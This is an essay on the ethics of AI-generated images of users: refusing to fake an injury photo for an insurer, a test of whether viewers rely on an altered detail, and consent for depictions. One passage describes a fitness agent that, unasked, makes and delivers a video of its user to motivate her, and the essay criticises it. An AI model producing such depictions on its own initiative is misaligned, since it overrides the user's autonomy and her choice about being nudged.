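A man asks for a photo of himself with a badly bruised leg and says he will send it to his insurer. He consents to being depicted this way, and he may be in excellent mental health. The model should still decline, because he can't consent on behalf of the company he wants to deceive.

If he wanted the same bruise for a film or a first-aid course, the model could generate the image and visibly mark it as synthetic. If he really is injured but his photo came out too dark, the model shouldn't darken the bruise either, because the insurer will treat the picture as evidence. It could help him take a better photo and describe the injury accurately.

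A useful test is whether viewers will make a decision that relies on the altered detail being true. If a man wants to appear in a generated suit on a company website, the the picture is fine by this test, since people don't decide whether to hire him based on the suit. A dating photo that makes him look 20 kilos lighter fails, because other people use it to decide whether to meet him. A light retouch is harder to classify, since people expect some flattery in a portrait.

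Kind deceptions are harder still. A woman in hospital might want to send her anxious mother a picture of herself on a beach. This seems more forgivable than fraud, but the mother may stay at home when she would have wanted to visit. The model could instead help the woman write a reassuring message that is true. A model often has only the user's word about who will see a picture, so a determined liar will get the picture by saying it is for a film. This is partly why the visible mark is useful, though the liar can crop it out.

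### Pictures the user didn't request

A fitness agent notices that its user has skipped the gym for two weeks. Without being asked, it makes a video of her running along a beach and puts it on her phone at breakfast. The agent may be acting in the spirit of its instructions, and the video might even get her exercising again.

Madary and Metzinger discuss a similar proposal to use virtual reality on the general public to make people save more or show less racial bias. They conclude that this may violate the autonomy of people who haven't sought to change in those ways. A commercial motive makes the problem worse. Requarth imagines a 17-year-old girl who finds a video of herself in her feed, getting ready for school in a dress she can't quite afford. Her skin is a little clearer than usual, and the dress is for sale. He suggests that she would ask why she doesn't look like herself.

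The agent should therefore ask in words first, for example whether she would like a short video to help her get started again. Even asking is a nudge, but she can decline without having seen anything. If she wants regular videos, she can give standing permission that specifies their subject, their frequency and when the permission ends. "Motivate me however you like" is too vague to cover a picture of her 20 kilos lighter.

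An agent with standing permission to make videos of a user should occasionally check with her, because otherwise it will keep making them after the videos have stopped helping. If she has ignored the last five, it should stop and ask. The evidence that people's own likenesses influence them is a reason to treat unrequested depictions seriously. The rule that the agent must ask first is based on a judgement about who should decide, so it would still be reasonable even if the videos worked very well.
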